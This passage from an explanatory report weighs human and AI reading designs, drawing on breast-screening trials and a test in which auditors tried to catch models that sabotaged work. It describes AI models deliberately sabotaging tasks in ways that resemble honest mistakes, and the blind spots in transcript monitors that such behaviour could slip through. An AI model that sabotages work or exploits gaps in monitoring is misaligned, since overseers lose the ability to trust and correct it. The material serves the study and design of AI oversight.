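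However, the benign models behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out. Treutlein and colleagues say the automated auditor would have succeeded alone if the comparison had been with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5. They expect much more difficulty with models whose sabotage is subtle and looks like honest mistakes. The test involved only five models and one human auditor, so it provides little evidence about how often such a team would fail.

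### Letting AI choose the cases or read them all

The best evidence on combining human and AI readers comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, a program scored every mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas on the riskier ones. Two radiologists read the mammograms with the highest score, one radiologist read the rest, and readers could ask for a consensus discussion.

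In a breast-screening trial, screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for ordinary double reading, and the false-alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups. The trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for showing that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports that radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

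MASAI changed the number of readers and gave them AI marks at the same time, so it can't show how much each change contributed. When its final findings came out, no other randomized trial of AI-supported screening had reported results. A trial of 700,000 women in the United Kingdom is now testing AI in place of the second reader (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*).

A radiologist still looked at every mammogram in MASAI. Other designs let AI clear some cases with no human reading, which saves more work but leaves no one to catch what the AI misses. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian analysis of past scans in which only those the AI rated high-risk would go to a radiologist. This would have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

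Sossavi and colleagues pooled 13 studies, covering about a million screenings, and compared the main AI designs with conventional screening. When AI selected which cases people read, or how many people read them, detection was about the same (ratio 1.02, 95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.07) and recalls fell by 11%. When AI read everything as an independent second reader, detection was also about the same (0.98, 0.92 to 1.05), but the effect on recalls varied widely. They warn that replacing a radiologist with AI may just move the work to arbitration.

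Nine of the 13 studies were simulations that reused verdicts radiologists had already given. These simulations can't show whether radiologists would read less carefully if they knew an AI was also reading, which is the main risk the loafing experiments suggest.

AI can also read every case alongside two human readers. In a Swedish study of 55,581 women from the pooled analysis, two radiologists found 4.50 cancers per 1,000 women, one radiologist with AI found 4.70, and two radiologists with AI found 4.84. In the study by de Vries and colleagues, the AI flagged 1,345 cases that two radiologists had cleared. Reviewers recalled 55 of these women, and 11 had cancer, or one cancer for every 122 flags. Nearly two-thirds of the extra reviews took under 30 seconds, but checking a flag on a long transcript would usually take much longer.

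For transcripts, the better design depends partly on how often both readers miss the same bad transcripts. In the first example of flag review, the monitor and reviewer each catch 84% of bad transcripts and wrongly flag 16% of harmless ones. Suppose they are given 1,000 transcripts, 20 of them bad.

| Design | Transcripts a person reads | Caught if misses are unrelated | Caught if both miss the same ones |
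|---|---|---|---|
| The person reads only what the monitor flags | about 174 | about 14 | about 17 |
| Both read everything and either can report | 1,000 | about 19 | about 17 |

If the person and the monitor miss the same transcripts, having the person read everything adds 826 readings and catches nothing more. If their misses are unrelated, it catches about five more transcripts, each requiring roughly 260 extra hours of reading at the pace of SHADE-Arena's annotators. Reading everything would also produce up to about 290 false reports to check, compared with about 25 when the person reads only flagged transcripts. A company that wants people to read beyond the monitor's flags should therefore give them a different question from the one the monitor is used for.

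People can't read every transcript in a search as large as Anthropic's, which covered 481 million, so AI has to do most of the selecting. Reading a random sample of the transcripts the monitor cleared would rarely catch what it missed. In the example, about three of the 826 cleared transcripts are bad, and a person who read 100 at random would probably see none of them.
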